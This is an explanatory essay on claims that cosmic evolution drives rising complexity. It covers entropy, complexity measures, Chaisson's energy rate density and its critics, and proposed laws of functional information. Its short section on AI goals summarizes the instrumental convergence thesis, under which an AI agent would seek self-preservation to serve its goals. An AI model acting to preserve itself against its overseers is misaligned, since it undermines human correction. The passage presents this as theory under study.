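# Cosmic evolution, rising complexity and the goals of artificial intelligence

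## The claims and the terms needed to judge them

Cosmic evolution is the account of physical, biological and cultural change since the Big Bang as one continuous history. Big history is the academic study and teaching of human history as part of that longer history. Some scientists, philosophers and technologists go further and conclude from cosmic evolution that the universe moves toward greater complexity, that intelligence is a late product of this movement, and that machines will continue it.

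Their views share an account of cosmic history. In the early universe, hot matter filled space almost evenly. Particles combined into atoms, gravity gathered the atoms into galaxies and stars, stars fused the heavier elements, and on at least one planet those elements formed the molecules of life. Life produced intelligence, and intelligent beings built societies and computers. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) compares this history to a 14-minute film, with one minute for each billion years, in which humankind appears within the last second.

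The idea is older than the Big Bang theory. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, the IBM researcher Charles Bennett (2012) traces the idea that conditions far from equilibrium let life on Earth organize itself back to Darwin and the English philosopher Herbert Spencer. Spencer went much further in *First Principles* (1862), presenting the change from uniform to differentiated structure as a law for stars, organisms and societies, though he expected dissolution to reverse it eventually. In *Creative Evolution* (1907), the French philosopher Henri Bergson replaced the law with a vital impulse that had no fixed destination. The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky studied living matter as a geological force, and later described the noosphere, a stage at which human thought and labour reshape the planet.

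### Five claims

Writers on the subject often run five claims together:

1. The past: the most complex things in the universe have become more complex so far.
2. Law: some law or mechanism makes this happen.
3. Destiny: the rise is inevitable and will continue, with intelligence as its carrier.
4. Value: the rise is good.
5. Goals: the rise is a guide to what an individual AI will want.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. In a long series of fair coin tosses, the longest run of heads so far can never shrink, yet nothing favours heads, so a rising record does not prove that a law is behind it. A law that produces complexity need not make complexity a destiny. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) gives the example of cream in coffee, where mixing first forms tendrils and then destroys them. An inevitable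 outcome need not be good either, since ageing overtakes every human being and hardly anyone infers from this that ageing is good. Even if greater complexity is good, an artificial intelligence need not pursue it, just as a chess program would still pick its moves by their score on the board.

The step from destiny to value is an example of a gap in reasoning that David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century. He observed that moralists move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example that sunshine is not a reason to go outside without a further premise, such as that warmth is better than cold.

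Chaisson accepts only the early claims in the list. He agrees with the claim about the past and proposes the flow of energy through systems as the mechanism, but he calls the path to humankind "aimless" and "meandering". In a later paper, *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* (Chaisson, 2015), he draws cosmic history as an arrow and warns in the caption that the arrowhead implies no direction except toward greater disorder, and that the data contain no evidence of purpose, plan or design. Objections to claims about destiny or value therefore do not refute his position.

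### Entropy, open systems and free energy

An old objection to this picture is that rising order breaks the second law of thermodynamics. Under that law, the total entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, never decreases. In Ludwig Boltzmann's form, entropy is S = k log W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same at large scale and k is a constant. A tidy state has far fewer such arrangements than a mixed one, so it has lower entropy.

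Energy flows through the Earth, so it is an open system in the broad sense, not an isolated one. The entropy of such a system can fall as long as the entropy of its surroundings rises by at least as much. A refrigerator, for example, cools its contents and warms the kitchen.

In *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics*, the physicist Emory Bunn (2009) applied the second law to life quantitatively. He treated the Earth, the Sun and their outgoing radiation as a single isolated system (he writes "closed"), so the second law requires only that sunlight add entropy at least as fast as life removes it. Entropy is heat divided by temperature, so a given amount of energy carries much more entropy at the Earth's temperature than at the Sun's. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts at roughly 300 kelvin, which produces about 3 × 10^37 k of entropy every second, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

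Bunn wanted a deliberately high estimate of the entropy decrease that life requires. An earlier calculation by Daniel Styer had assumed that organisms become a thousand times more improbable each century. Bunn thought this far too low, since a rough estimate for just the proteins of one *E. coli* bacterium gave a factor of 10^25 per century. He therefore imagined a dead Earth with all the atoms of today's living matter loose in its atmosphere, and calculated the entropy decrease needed to put every atom in its exact present quantum state. Even with a hundredfold allowance on the carbon in living things, the decrease is about 10^44 k. The entropy produced by sunlight offsets this in about 10^7 seconds, less than a year, and life has had about four billion years, so the objection from the second law fails by a very wide margin.

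Organisms live on free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. Discover's *Free Energy and the Meaning of Life* defines it roughly as total energy minus temperature times entropy. Free energy falls as entropy rises, but a store of it can last a long time until something releases it. Petrol and oxygen, for example, can sit together harmlessly until there is a spark.

This free energy originally came from the low entropy of the early universe, when matter was spread almost evenly. On cosmic scales, evenly spread matter has low entropy because gravity can still pull it together, whereas gas that fills a box evenly has reached its highest entropy and can do no work. Lineweaver and Egan (2008), in *Life, gravity and the second law of thermodynamics*, trace all the free energy that life requires to this starting condition. In their account, gravitational collapse produced differences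 in density and temperature, and stars, storms and organisms exist because the universe has not yet reached equilibrium.

Thermodynamics, as Chaisson puts it, specifies what can happen and not what necessarily will, so none of this amounts to a law of rising complexity. Free energy is also not a measure of complexity. Bennett notes in *Complexity in the Universe* that a vat of nitroglycerine has more free energy than a human body. Similarly, the Sun is far from equilibrium, but its hot, turbulent gas soon erases almost every detail of its past, such as where old sunspots lay. Complex structure needs a supply of free energy to arise and persist, but it needs other conditions as well.

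### Why complexity is hard to measure

Even the modest claim about the past needs a measure of complexity, and there is no agreed one. In *Measuring complexity* (2019), the physicist Karoline Wiesner and the philosopher James Ladyman argue that there cannot be one, because complexity is a collection of features (many interacting parts, disorder, feedback, memory, modularity and others) and any single number captures at most one or two of them. They cite a list of more than forty proposed measures, which is itself incomplete.

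The best-known measures of complexity give different results for a crystal, a gas and a living cell. For each one, a string of bits x can record the positions of all its atoms.

Algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes a standard computer print x and halt. The crystal scores low because a short program can repeat one pattern. The gas scores highest because its atoms follow no pattern, so the program has to list them. The cell falls in between. This order is plainly wrong for complexity, and Bennett concludes that K measures randomness. On his account, a genome's algorithmic information largely reflects "frozen accidents", features that could just as well have evolved differently.

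Bennett's own proposal, logical depth, measures the program's running time instead of its length. The depth of x at significance s is the least time that any program at most s bits longer than the shortest one takes to produce x. A crystal and a gas are both shallow, since "repeat this" and "print this list" both run fast. A cell is deep, because any short program that produces it has to compute something like the long history that led to it. An old rock may still be shallow if a computer could simulate its uneventful past quickly.

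Depth also follows what Bennett calls a slow growth law, under which a fast process has only a low probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one. He illustrates it with a flask of sterile broth. Adding one bacterium barely changes the flask's free energy but greatly raises its complexity. Its millions of descendants then use up a great deal of free energy but add very little complexity.

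The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed another measure, effective complexity, which is the length of the shortest description of an object's regularities, leaving out the random detail. Formally, the effective complexity of a string x is K(E), where E is a set of strings that share x's regularities and of which x is a typical member. For the gas, E is the set of all strings of the same length as x, which has a very short description. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) proved in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* that incompressible strings are always simple in this sense. They also proved that a string whose effective complexity is above a certain threshold must have astronomically large logical depth, which is Bennett's measure.

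| Measure | Crystal | Gas | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic complexity | Low | Highest | Between |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | High |
| Effective complexity | Low | Low | High |

The last two rows match intuition, but the entries for the cell are judgements, and nobody can calculate them exactly. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a string, and *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025), a comparison of complexity measures, lists logical depth as difficult to approximate. Effective complexity also depends on what the observer counts as a regularity, as Gell-Mann and Lloyd conceded.

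Aaronson and colleagues found that sophistication, a measure closely related to effective complexity, stays small for almost any output of a short program with random steps. Such a program can simulate any system that starts in a simple state and evolves by simple rules. If the universe is such a system, its sophistication has almost certainly stayed small throughout its history.

For their coffee cup they used a cruder measure that they could compute. They smoothed the picture to remove fine random detail, then estimated the algorithmic complexity of what remained, which is usually approximated by the size of a compressed file. When the simulated particles did not interact, they showed mathematically that this "apparent complexity" never becomes large. When the particles did interact, it rose in simulation to a peak comparable to the width of the cup and then fell, while entropy only rose,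 but they had no proof of the peak. They suggest that the universe follows the same curve, from a smooth beginning through stars and planets to heat death in about 10^100 years, when black holes will have evaporated and expansion will have scattered the remaining particles.

Biologists also struggle to measure the complexity of real organisms. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs and the lungfish genome about 133 billion, while humans have some 22,300 genes and bananas some 37,000. Chaisson cites such figures as a reason to stop counting parts and use energy rate density, the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second. Others prefer functional information, which reflects how small a share of possible configurations can perform a given function. A claim that complexity has risen means little unless it specifies which of these quantities has risen and in what system.

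### Goals and intelligence

Judging the claim about what an AI will want requires different terms. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants as a means to something else. Most people who file a tax return do so instrumentally, to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Under this definition, an agent can be intelligent whether or not its ends are wise or decent.

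Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine a goal of their choice.

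The related instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals are likely to share some instrumental goals. An agent can usually do more to achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is, if it survives, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it does not value its own existence. A prediction that all advanced machines will seek some particular thing could therefore be about their instrumental goals or their final goals. Only a prediction about final goals bears on the orthogonality thesis.

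Arbital distinguishes two strengths of the thesis. The weak form is that, for any goal that is feasible to pursue, some possible agent pursues it intelligently. The strong form is that such an agent need not be any more complicated or less efficient than the goal requires. Both forms contradict what Arbital calls "inevitablist" theses, such as the claim that any sufficiently reflective machine would reject a trivial goal and come to value all sapient life. Neither form implies anything about which goals are good or which machines people will choose to build. Someone could accept both forms and still expect commerce, training methods or a wider evolutionary trend to make some final goals much more common than others.

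## Energy rate density as a measure of cosmic complexity

Eric Chaisson proposes energy rate density, written Φm, as a single measure of complexity for systems as different as galaxies and frogs. In *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, Chaisson (2011) supported the proposal with calculated values for stars, plants and human societies. He added galaxies, animals, brains and machines in later papers.

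He proposes that Φm measures how complex a system is, and that the flow of energy is part of the reason complex systems arise at all. He calls this a working hypothesis, and he prefers energy to information because he can define it, measure it and state its units.

### Power divided by mass

The formula is

Φm = P / m

where P is power in ergs per second and m is mass in grams. An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, and 1 watt per kilogram is 10,000 erg/s/g. Four of Chaisson's cases show the arithmetic:

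- **The Sun** emits about 4 × 10^33 ergs per second and has a mass of about 2 × 10^33 grams, so its Φm is 2.
- **A human body** takes in about 2,800 kilocalories of food a day, which is roughly 130 watts. For a mass of 65 kilograms that is 2 watts per kilogram, or 20,000 erg/s/g.
- **A human brain** uses about 20 watts and has a mass of about 1.35 kilograms. That is nearly 15 watts per kilogram, or 150,000 erg/s/g.
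- **World society** used about 18 terawatts in 2010, or 1.8 × 10^20 ergs per second. Seven billion people at about 50 kilograms each have a mass of 3.5 × 10^14 grams, so the result is about 500,000.

Gram for gram, a person uses ten thousand times as much energy as the Sun releases. The Sun is bright because it is enormous, even though each gram of it releases very little energy.

The 2010 paper gives these average values, with the age of each kind of system:

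| System | Age (billions of years) | Φm (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Human society | 0 | 500,000 |
| Animals | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Plants | 3 | 900 |
| Earth's geosphere | 4 | 75 |
| Sun | 5 | 2 |
| Milky Way | 12 | 0.5 |

Younger kinds of system have higher values, with a rise of six orders of magnitude. Chaisson plots each value at the date when that kind of system originated, but some of the values are present-day ones. The Sun's value of 2 is current and is about double what it was when the Sun formed. Earth's value of 75 is for today's air and upper ocean, while he estimates about 10 for the newly formed planet. The curve therefore compares systems of different ages and does not follow any one of them through time.

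He also traces energy rate density through several separate histories, and in most of them it rises too. The Sun's value should rise from 1 at birth to about 4 when it leaves its long stable phase, 120 as a red giant and perhaps 2,000 shortly before its fusion ends. The remnant, a white dwarf that glows only with stored heat, would have a value of about 0.002, which would fall toward zero. Among plants, the values rise from 900 for algae to 5,500 for evergreen trees, 7,200 for deciduous trees and 22,500 for maize and sugarcane.

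For human groups, Chaisson divides all the energy that people use, including fuel and the work of animals, by the mass of the people:

| Group | Thousands of years ago | Φm (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Australopithecines | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 300 | 40,000 |
| Agriculturists | 10 | 100,000 |
| Industrialists | 0.2 | 500,000 |
| Technologists | 0 | 2,000,000 |

"Technologists" are the people of the most energy-intensive countries, such as the United States, where energy use is about 12.5 kilowatts per person. Energy rate density rose similarly in engines. Nikolaus Otto's coal-fired engine of 1878 had about 40,000 erg/s/g, Daimler's petrol engine of 1899 about 220,000, and the Wright brothers' aircraft engine of 1903 about a million.

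### Survival within a range of energy flow

Chaisson proposes that a generalized form of natural selection drives the rise in energy rate density. Every complex system needs energy to build and maintain its structure. Too little energy starves a system, and too much burns it or breaks it apart. The optimum range between these limits differs from one kind of system to another. Chance produces variation, systems that can use the available energy within their range survive, and the environment removes the rest, a process Chaisson calls "nonrandom elimination".

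Systems become more complex at certain critical levels of energy flow, where they can change abruptly into a new steady state. For example, water in a pan heated from below starts to circulate in regular rolls once the temperature difference between the bottom and the top is large enough. Some of the new states can handle a larger energy flow per gram than the old one. If those states last, the system can reach the next critical level, and the process can repeat.

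Chaisson applies this account to biology, suggesting that flowering plants displaced many conifers and their relatives partly because they had larger energy budgets. Flowering plants grow faster, and their nutrient-rich leaves decay quickly and enrich the soil for their own growth. He also applies it to technology, where customers do the selecting, as when farmers replaced horses with steam engines and later with petrol engines. He describes this as closer to Lamarck's idea of evolution than to Darwin's, because makers deliberately pass on acquired improvements.

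Chaisson's third domain, the stars, is the most contentious. As a star of ten solar masses goes through successive rounds of fusion, its Φm rises from about 600 with hydrogen to 1,800 with helium, 2,600 with carbon and 4,000 with oxygen. The star builds up layers of different elements and then explodes, and the debris enriches the gas from which later stars form. The Sun is too light to fuse carbon, so Chaisson says nature will select it out of the population of stars.

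"Survival" has an odd meaning here, because the massive star that counts as selected lasts about 50 million years, whereas the Sun fuses hydrogen for about 11 billion. The dimmest dwarf stars, which have some of the lowest energy rate densities, last even longer. Chaisson remarks in his 2014 paper that simpler systems usually survive best. Massive stars shape later generations through the elements they scatter, but a new star does not inherit its structure from a parent as an organism does. Chaisson acknowledges that stars have no genes, inheritance or competition in the biological sense.

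The mechanism is also easier to test for stars than for species and societies. Astrophysicists can calculate in advance how much mass a star needs to fuse carbon. For species and societies, Chaisson mostly infers the optimum range from the systems that exist. Unless someone can work out the range independently, saying that survivors use energy optimally adds little to saying that they survived.

Chaisson's data also don't establish the direction of cause. He writes that energy is the cause and complexity the effect. But an animal with a large brain needs more food to run it, so a high energy flow could equally be a result of complexity. Both could be true at once, and the correlation between energy flow and complexity would look much the same in each case.

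### What Chaisson does not claim

Chaisson's hypothesis claims less than some popular accounts of cosmic history suggest. He finds no extremum principle, a law that systems maximize or minimize some quantity, in his data, which sets him apart from proponents of maximum power or maximum entropy production. He thinks a suitable energy flow is probably necessary for complexity but may not be sufficient, just as a plant needs water and carbon dioxide as well as light.

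Chaisson sees no goal in the rise of complexity. In animal evolution, he argues, each increase in energy use simply gave some species an advantage in the circumstances of the time. He expects complexity to keep growing as the universe expands, but does not think anyone can predict the forms it will take.

He also does not claim that Φm can rank individual species, and he reports no strong correlation between Φm and evolution for individual members of the animal kingdom. Fish and amphibians average about 4,000 and reptiles about 3,000, but the differences among them are not statistically significant. Mammals, at about 40,000, and birds, at about 90,000, are clearly higher than these cold-blooded animals. Small mammals tend to have higher values than large ones, and a mouse has about twice the Φm of a person. Sugarcane, at 22,500, is also slightly higher than the human body.

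Chaisson does not equate Φm with intelligence. A jet aircraft has a far higher Φm than its pilot, but he concludes only that the aircraft may be more complex.

### Whether the measure tracks complexity

In *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric* (2023), the physician Ken Solis examined the hypothesis as a medical researcher would examine a new diagnostic test. Solis worked mainly from Chaisson's book *Cosmic Evolution* (2001), which contains many of the same ideas and some more extreme values.

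Solis's central objection is circularity. Suppose a researcher reports that a new blood test detected every heart attack, but counts a heart attack only when the test is positive. The perfect score would mean nothing, because nobody compared the test with an established method such as an electrocardiogram. Similarly, Solis argues, Chaisson never checks Φm against other measures of complexity. When a value conflicts with ordinary judgement, Chaisson tends to trust the value and revise the judgement.

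The 2010 paper further supports this objection. Chaisson explains there that he divided by mass because stars and galaxies handle vastly more energy than living things, even though living things are probably more complex. Since he chose the formula partly to rank life above the stars, that part of the ranking is not independent evidence for the formula. The order within each group is a better test, because dividing by mass does not settle it in advance.

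In Solis's view, galaxies fail this test. The Milky Way ranks below the Sun in Chaisson's figures, even though it contains the Sun, billions of other stars, planets, nebulae and black holes. People normally think of a whole as at least as complex as its parts, since it includes them and their interactions. Solis partly reconciles the ranking with this intuition by noting that about 75 to 80 per cent of the galaxy's stars are red dwarfs, with a Φm of only about 0.1, so a typical star does fall below the galaxy's value of 0.5.

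When the energy flows of the parts add up to the flow of the whole, the Φm of the whole is the average of the parts' values, weighted by mass. The brain has nearly 15 watts per kilogram and the rest of the body about 1.7, so the whole body has 2. The whole therefore cannot have a higher Φm than the part with the highest value, however intricately the parts work together. This is a more basic problem than the choice of a typical star, because interaction among parts is central to most ideas of complexity.

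Chaisson accepts the result for galaxies. He once described the Milky Way as no less complex than a tropical forest, but later withdrew the comparison as a subjective impression. He now argues that repeated collisions keep galaxies disorderly, much as a train crash leaves wreckage. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't need Φm. Chaisson also revised his judgement after he had the value, which is the habit Solis objects to.

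Microbes present a harder problem. Solis takes these values from the 2001 book:

| System | Φm (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|
| *Azotobacter*, a soil bacterium | 10^7 |
| *E. coli* | 10^6 |
| Person riding a bicycle | about 10^5 |
| *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism with a nucleus | 10^4 |
| Average plant | 900 |
| Some bacteria in poor environments | about 1 |

On these figures, a bacterium can score about ten thousand times as high as the average plant, while a starved one scores lower than the Sun. In the book, Chaisson explained this by saying that *Azotobacter* spends long periods as a dormant spore and that small cells have a large surface area for their volume. Solis replies that *E. coli* forms no spores and that plants have dormant seeds. The point about surface area is correct, but it means that Φm depends strongly on size, which is a different property from complexity. Bennett's flask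 of broth raises the same doubt, because the bacteria multiplying in it use up energy while adding hardly any new complexity.

The most surprising ranking places a computer chip above the human brain. *Cosmic Evolution* gave a 1999 Pentium II processor an energy rate density of 10^11, nearly a million times that of the brain, and concluded that the chip was more complex because it calculated faster. Solis objects that a brain has some 86 to 100 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections, and that it does far more than calculate. He would not count a chip as a complex system, because it does not organize itself, adapt or behave in unexpected ways. This second objection relies on his own list of seven features, and other lists would include some machines. Still, ranking the chip above the brain counts against the measure on almost any list.

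Solis also points out that Chaisson's figures count total energy rather than free energy, the part that can do work. Chaisson acknowledged this in the book and described his values as estimates meant to show general trends. Counting total energy means that waste raises the score. An old 60-watt filament bulb and a 9-watt LED lamp give about the same light, but for a similar mass the filament bulb has a much higher Φm, though it is the simpler device. Total power also underrates the brain's efficient design, since mental work adds at most about 5 per cent to the brain's energy use.

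Two smaller examples show how easily energy can be mistaken for order or complexity. Chaisson compares the heat released by burning hay, wood and coal, and takes the higher values as a sign of greater order in the material. Solis answers that natural gas releases about twice as much heat as anthracite, a hard coal, although a gas has almost no order. Chaisson also treats cycling as more complex than fishing because it takes more energy. Solis notes that most of that energy goes to the large leg muscles and very little to balance. Playing a musical instrument takes less energy than cycling but much more skill.

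Solis still suspects that Φm generally agrees with the main transitions that big historians recognize, perhaps rising on average from stars to bacteria to larger organisms. He wants researchers to test this with many examples at each level, as a medical trial tests many patients. Until then, he thinks Φm may do no better than a well-considered estimate.

### Averages, outliers and flight

Chaisson answered several objections of this kind in his 2014 paper, nine years before Solis's critique. His main reply is that his values are averages for broad categories and that exceptions are normal. For example, human beings include jockeys and basketball players, and galaxies include a rare active type that flares briefly. Evolution needs such variation to work. Chaisson therefore expects few systems to lie exactly on his curves and expects neighbouring categories to overlap.

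Chaisson also warns against comparing a resting system with an active one. A horse has about 8,000 erg/s/g at rest and 500,000 at full exertion. Murres, a type of seabird, have about 30,000 at rest and about a million in flight. Many apparent conflicts disappear when both animals are resting, and mammals then have much higher rates than reptiles of similar size. This reply works well for animals, because biologists can measure their resting rates in a standard way. It is harder to apply to bacteria, which may live for long periods in very different states, or to machines. Chaisson assigns a car about a million erg/s/g, assuming it runs for a few hours a day, but averaging the same fuel use over 24 hours gives about 300,000.

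He also replies that the high values for birds may be correct, because flying animals move in three dimensions and need special lungs, muscles and wings to do it. He observes that birds have the highest values among vertebrates, insects among invertebrates and aircraft among machines. But flight also takes a lot of energy because the flyer must work against gravity, and a heavy object needs more power to stay up whether or not it is complex. Separating the two explanations would require a measure of a bird's complexity that did not already include its energy use.

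A trend can survive a few scattered exceptions, but an exception that applies to a whole class needs an explanation. Chaisson's 2014 claim that life-forms, without exception, have higher energy rate densities than stars and galaxies conflicts with his own 2010 figures. In those figures, a massive star fusing oxygen has a value of about 4,000, more than four times that of the average plant and about the same as that of a fish. The averages still differ widely because such stars are rare and this phase is brief.

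### Where a system ends

Calculating Φm requires deciding what belongs to the system, and this decision can change the result considerably. The Milky Way's value was 0.5 in the 2010 table but about 0.1 in the 2014 paper, although the estimate of the galaxy's light had not changed significantly. Chaisson (2011) explains the difference in *Energy Rate Density. II. Probing Further a New Complexity Metric*.

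The visible part of the galaxy shines with about 3 × 10^10 times the power of the Sun and has about 2 × 10^11 times its mass. Its power per unit mass is therefore about a seventh of the Sun's, and since the Sun's Φm is 2, the galaxy's is about 0.3. Chaisson treats this as close enough to the rounded 0.5 in the earlier table. But the galaxy's outer gas clouds orbit too fast for the visible matter's gravity to hold them, so astronomers infer a large halo of dark matter, which adds mass but emits no detectable light. The halo brings the total mass to about 10^12 Suns, and Chaisson puts Φm at no more than a third of the previous figure, or about 0.1. At that value the galaxy no longer ranks above a red dwarf, so Solis's partial defense fails.

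Chaisson draws the boundary differently for the Earth. He divides the solar power by the mass of the air and upper ocean alone, which gives about 75, because sunlight does not flow through the rest of the planet. If he included the whole Earth, the same sunlight would give about 0.0002, far below the Sun's value. Heat from the interior adds only about 5 × 10^-8 for each gram of the planet. His reason for excluding the deep Earth is sensible, but he could exclude dark matter for the same reason, since starlight does not flow through that in any useful sense either.

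For society, he counts the mass of the people and omits buildings, roads and vehicles. He compares these to clothes, which are left out of the calculation for a human body, or to the soil around an ant colony. But most of society's energy passes through the things he omits. Fuel burns in engines, furnaces and power stations, so the calculation includes their power but not their mass.

Society's high Φm depends on counting the energy of its machines while leaving out the mass of its machines, buildings and roads. If each person's share of that mass were just 1.6 tonnes, the mass of the average car in Chaisson's own example, including it would lower society's Φm from about 500,000 to about 16,000, which is less than the value for a single human body. The missing mass is a simpler explanation for society's high value than Chaisson's, which is that the whole exceeds the sum of its parts.

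Φm is still meaningful. Engineers often use power per kilogram, and the per-person figures for human history show a large increase in energy use. But comparing very different systems requires a single rule for drawing their boundaries, and Chaisson's choice of boundary varies from case to case.

### An AI accelerator at three boundaries

The problem is easy to see in AI hardware. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a computer rack that data centres began to install in large numbers in 2025. It holds 72 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI. Each processor draws up to about 1,200 watts. The full rack draws about 120 kilowatts and has a mass of about 1.36 tonnes.

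Each processor consists of two pieces of silicon, each with an area of about 800 square millimetres and a thickness of about 0.8 millimetres. At a density of 2.33 grams per cubic centimetre, the bare silicon has a total mass of about 3 grams. The calculation assumes a mass of 1.5 kilograms for the module, which includes the processor, its memory, circuit board and cooling plate. The result for the module is inversely proportional to this mass, so doubling the mass would halve the result.

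| Boundary | Power | Mass | Φm (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare silicon | 1,200 W | 3 g | about 4 × 10^9 |
| Module (assumed mass) | 1,200 W | 1.5 kg | about 8 × 10^6 |
| Full rack | 120 kW | 1,360 kg | about 9 × 10^5 |
| Human brain, for comparison | 20 W | 1.35 kg | about 1.5 × 10^5 |

The first figure is slightly too high, because some of the 1,200 watts goes to memory outside the two pieces of silicon. Even so, the bare silicon has about 27,000 times the Φm of a brain, while the rack has only about six times as much. That difference, a factor of more than 4,000, is larger than the gap between plants and human society in Chaisson's 2010 table.

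The boundary could be widened further to include the pumps, power equipment and building that a rack needs to run. If the rack's share of these came to about 6.6 tonnes, the total mass would be 8 tonnes and Φm would be the same as the brain's. But a brain also needs a body, and the human body as a whole has a Φm of only 20,000. Both points are fair, so it remains unclear which two systems to compare.

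The Pentium II's value of 10^11 probably depends on a narrower boundary than any of these. It implies 10 kilowatts per gram. A desktop processor of the time drew some tens of watts, so the calculation can have counted only a few milligrams, much less than all the silicon in the chip. Taken at face value, the figure would make a processor from 1999 about 25 times as complex as the silicon of a 2025 AI accelerator. In 2014, by contrast, Chaisson listed computers alongside cars at about 10^6, close to the value for the full rack.

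Better engineering can also lower energy rate density (Φm). If a new chip did the same calculations with half the power and had the same mass, its Φm would be half as large.

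## Proposed laws by which complexity must increase

Chaisson offers energy flow as a mechanism for rising complexity but finds no extremum principle in his data. Other researchers have proposed laws under which complexity must rise. The broadest is the law of increasing functional information, which nine scientists and philosophers proposed in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023). They accept Chaisson's observation about energy rate density but call a purely energetic account incomplete because it leaves out information and selection.

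### Functional information and its law

The measure is older than the law. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) traces it to a 2003 article by the biologist Jack Szostak, who objected that algorithmic complexity ignores what a molecule does. The formula is

I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

where E is how well a configuration performs some chosen function, and F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform it at least that well. The result is in bits.

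For example, Anthony Keefe and Szostak searched a library of random proteins in 2001 and estimated that about one in 10^11 could bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The functional information is therefore −log₂(10^−11), or about 36.5 bits. Picking such a protein at random is about as likely as tossing 36 or 37 heads in a row. Functional information ranges from zero bits, when every configuration performs the function, to log₂ N bits, when only one of N configurations does. An RNA strand of ten units has 4^10 possible sequences, about a million, so its functional information cannot exceed 20 bits.

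The proposed law is that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. Wong and colleagues apply it to stars, minerals and life alike. In each case many parts can combine in a huge number of ways, some process keeps producing new combinations, and some combinations last longer than others. They distinguish three kinds of selection:

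- **Static persistence.** Some structures last because a barrier stops them from changing into something more stable. Diamond survives at the Earth's surface, although graphite is more stable there.
- **Dynamic persistence.** A star, a hurricane or an organism lasts while matter and energy pass through it. Any process that helps it continue counts as a function. A fire, for instance, heats nearby material until that burns too.
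- **Novelty.** Where many useful configurations remain untried, systems that can keep finding new functions have an advantage. Feathers may first have kept animals warm and only later helped them to fly.

The best evidence comes from molecules and programs whose function an experimenter can measure. Szostak made a large set of RNA strands, kept those that bound a target molecule best, mutated them and repeated the process. The functional information of the selected strands rose toward its theoretical maximum. In 2007 he and the mineralogist Robert Hazen, who later co-authored the law, found a similar rise in evolving computer programs, sometimes in sudden jumps. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), a study of digital organisms, supports a related claim about the information in a genome. It reports much stronger selection on information than on sequence length, and concludes that information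 must increase in a fixed environment. It adds that past extinctions suggest information may not always have increased.

The law follows largely from the definition of functional information. As the required level of performance rises, the fraction of configurations that reach it can only shrink or stay the same. So if selection improves performance, functional information cannot fall. Whether selection does improve performance is an empirical question. Mutations can destroy a function faster than selection restores it, and in a small population the best performers can die out by chance.

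Functional information can also rise without any improvement in performance. Wong and colleagues note that it increases when the space of possibilities expands, as when exploding stars supply new elements that can form minerals. If the number of possible configurations grows a thousandfold and the number of working ones stays the same, functional information rises by about 10 bits, though nothing works any better.

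### Who chooses the function

An enzyme may carry a lot of functional information for one reaction and almost none for another. Wong and colleagues reply that this dependence on context is not subjective, because a researcher can specify the function and environment objectively. That is true once someone has picked the function, but the formula gives no way to pick it.

The function is sometimes obvious. Hazen and Wong extended their argument in a 2026 book, *Time's Second Arrow*, and Wong gave the example of cocktails in an interview with Carnegie Science. People have tried many combinations of ingredients, and bars serve the few that taste good. The function is taste, and drinkers select for it. Minerals have no equivalent of the drinkers. Hazen's answer, as Quanta Magazine reports it, is that a mineral's "function" means only that some process favours it over other possible combinations.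 For minerals, the law then amounts to little more than the statement that durable minerals last, although the history of which minerals formed, and when, is still informative.

Comparing whole systems is harder still, because functions give only a partial order, in which many pairs of organisms have no ranking. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen's example of two systems, one that can survive situations A, B and C and one that can survive C, D and E. Neither is more functionally complex than the other, though both rank below a system that can survive all five. A claim that the functional information of the whole biosphere has risen therefore requires a single function for the biosphere, or a rule for adding up different ones.

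### Whether the law can be tested

The astrobiologist Sara Walker told Quanta Magazine that she could see no objective test of the law, and asked what an experiment would look for and how anyone would control it. Hazen concedes that nobody can calculate the functional information of most physical objects, or even of a single cell. He compares this to the asteroid belt, whose exact motion also can't be calculated, though engineers can approximate it well enough to steer spacecraft through the belt. This comparison is too favorable to the law, because astronomers know the equations for asteroids and can estimate the error in their approximations, but nobody knows even roughly what fraction of possible molecular arrangements would work as a cell.

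Wong and colleagues propose one test, on Saturn's moon Titan. Sunlight breaks up methane in Titan's atmosphere, producing hydrogen, acetylene and other molecules. On the surface, acetylene might form graphene, a sheet of carbon atoms that holds hydrogen well. The stored hydrogen could then react with other organic material to make new methane, which would keep the cycle going. They suggest that selection for hydrogen storage could favour graphene over compounds that store hydrogen poorly, and that NASA's planned *Dragonfly* mission could look for graphene.

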